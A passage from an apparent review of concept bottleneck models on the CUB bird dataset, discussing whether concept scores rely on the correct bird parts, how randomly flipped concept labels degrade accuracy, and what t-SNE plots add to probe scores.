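Three studies tested this more directly. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 images of birds from 33 species, each with one attribute changed. Given a blue jay with a yellow crown, a bottleneck model returned the exact set of concept values for a blue jay, including a blue crown. Models trained on labels for individual images also failed to detect the changed attributes reliably. Some of the failures may have occurred because the images are synthetic, although people checked samples for every attribute.

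In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered parts of real photographs. Covering either the relevant part of the bird or an irrelevant one changed the concept accuracy of two bottleneck models on CUB by at most 3.5 points.

Saralajew and colleagues built a model that calculates each concept score from a single 33 × 33 pixel patch. They could therefore check whether the patch with the highest score lay near the right part of the bird. The table gives the share of cases in which it did.

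| Part named by the concept | One set of labels per species | Labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on species labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wing and tail. Training on labels for each photograph made this less common, but the model still rarely used the tail or legs. Small patches alone therefore don't ensure that a model uses the right part of the bird.

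The patches limited how much information about the species the concept scores contained. A linear probe on the scores identified 72% of the species correctly with the whole bird as input, and 43% with the patches. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%, so some of the lost information was probably genuine evidence about shapes and patterns too large for a patch.

### Training with random mistakes

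Park and colleagues studied a different kind of label error by flipping concept labels at random during training. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points. With 40% flipped, species accuracy fell from 74.3% to 4.0%, while concept accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%. As with the misprediction-overlap score, a modest average error per concept can greatly reduce the accuracy of a prediction that needs many concepts at once.

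About 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. With 40% of labels flipped, their accuracy was 39.6%, compared with 98.6% for the rest. Some of this difference is expected, since Park and colleagues defined the group as the concepts whose accuracy fell by more than the average. But for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all in this group.

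Some of the damage depends on the training method. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that models trained with a different loss function degraded much less when 10% to 40% of the labels were flipped. These experiments show how random mistakes affect training. Voting has removed most such mistakes from CUB's species labels, but they remain in the original annotations. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) used CUB's human labels to check an AI model's annotations and warned that the resulting accuracies may be unrepresentative because the human labels are so noisy.

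### What the plots add to the scores

For the bird network, Kazhdan and colleagues made t-SNE plots of six layers, coloured by each of the five most important concepts. The concept values separate much better after the last inception block, but some points remain mixed even in later layers. They infer from this that the probes will make mistakes. The plots alone can't establish that, but the F1 and misprediction-overlap scores confirm it.

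The study gives only the best result for each concept, not results for each layer, so the plots add information about depth. The late separation makes sense for labels that group whole species, because such groups are unlikely to form clusters until the species do. In Doimo's ResNet152, species clusters formed only in the last few layers. Linear probes improved much earlier in that network, so the plots don't show how well a probe would do in the middle of the bird network.

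The t-SNE plots and label-spreading scores for dSprites both depend on which images are close neighbours, so they should usually agree and are not independent evidence. A linear probe at every layer would have tested linear separability, which the plots don't show.

Park and colleagues' plots show how label errors can cause mixing. With clean training labels, birds with and without blue upperparts form distinct groups, and the groups blur as the share of flipped labels increases. The comparison is meaningful only if the plotted points are coloured by the clean labels, because flipped labels would mix the colours even if the activations stayed the same.

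Kazhdan and colleagues could have helped explain the mixed points in the bird network with another plot, marking the photographs whose species the network got wrong. If those made up most of the mixed points, the mixing would mainly reflect confusion between species. The remaining mixed points would be worth checking for hidden parts, unusual plumage and poorly fitted probes.
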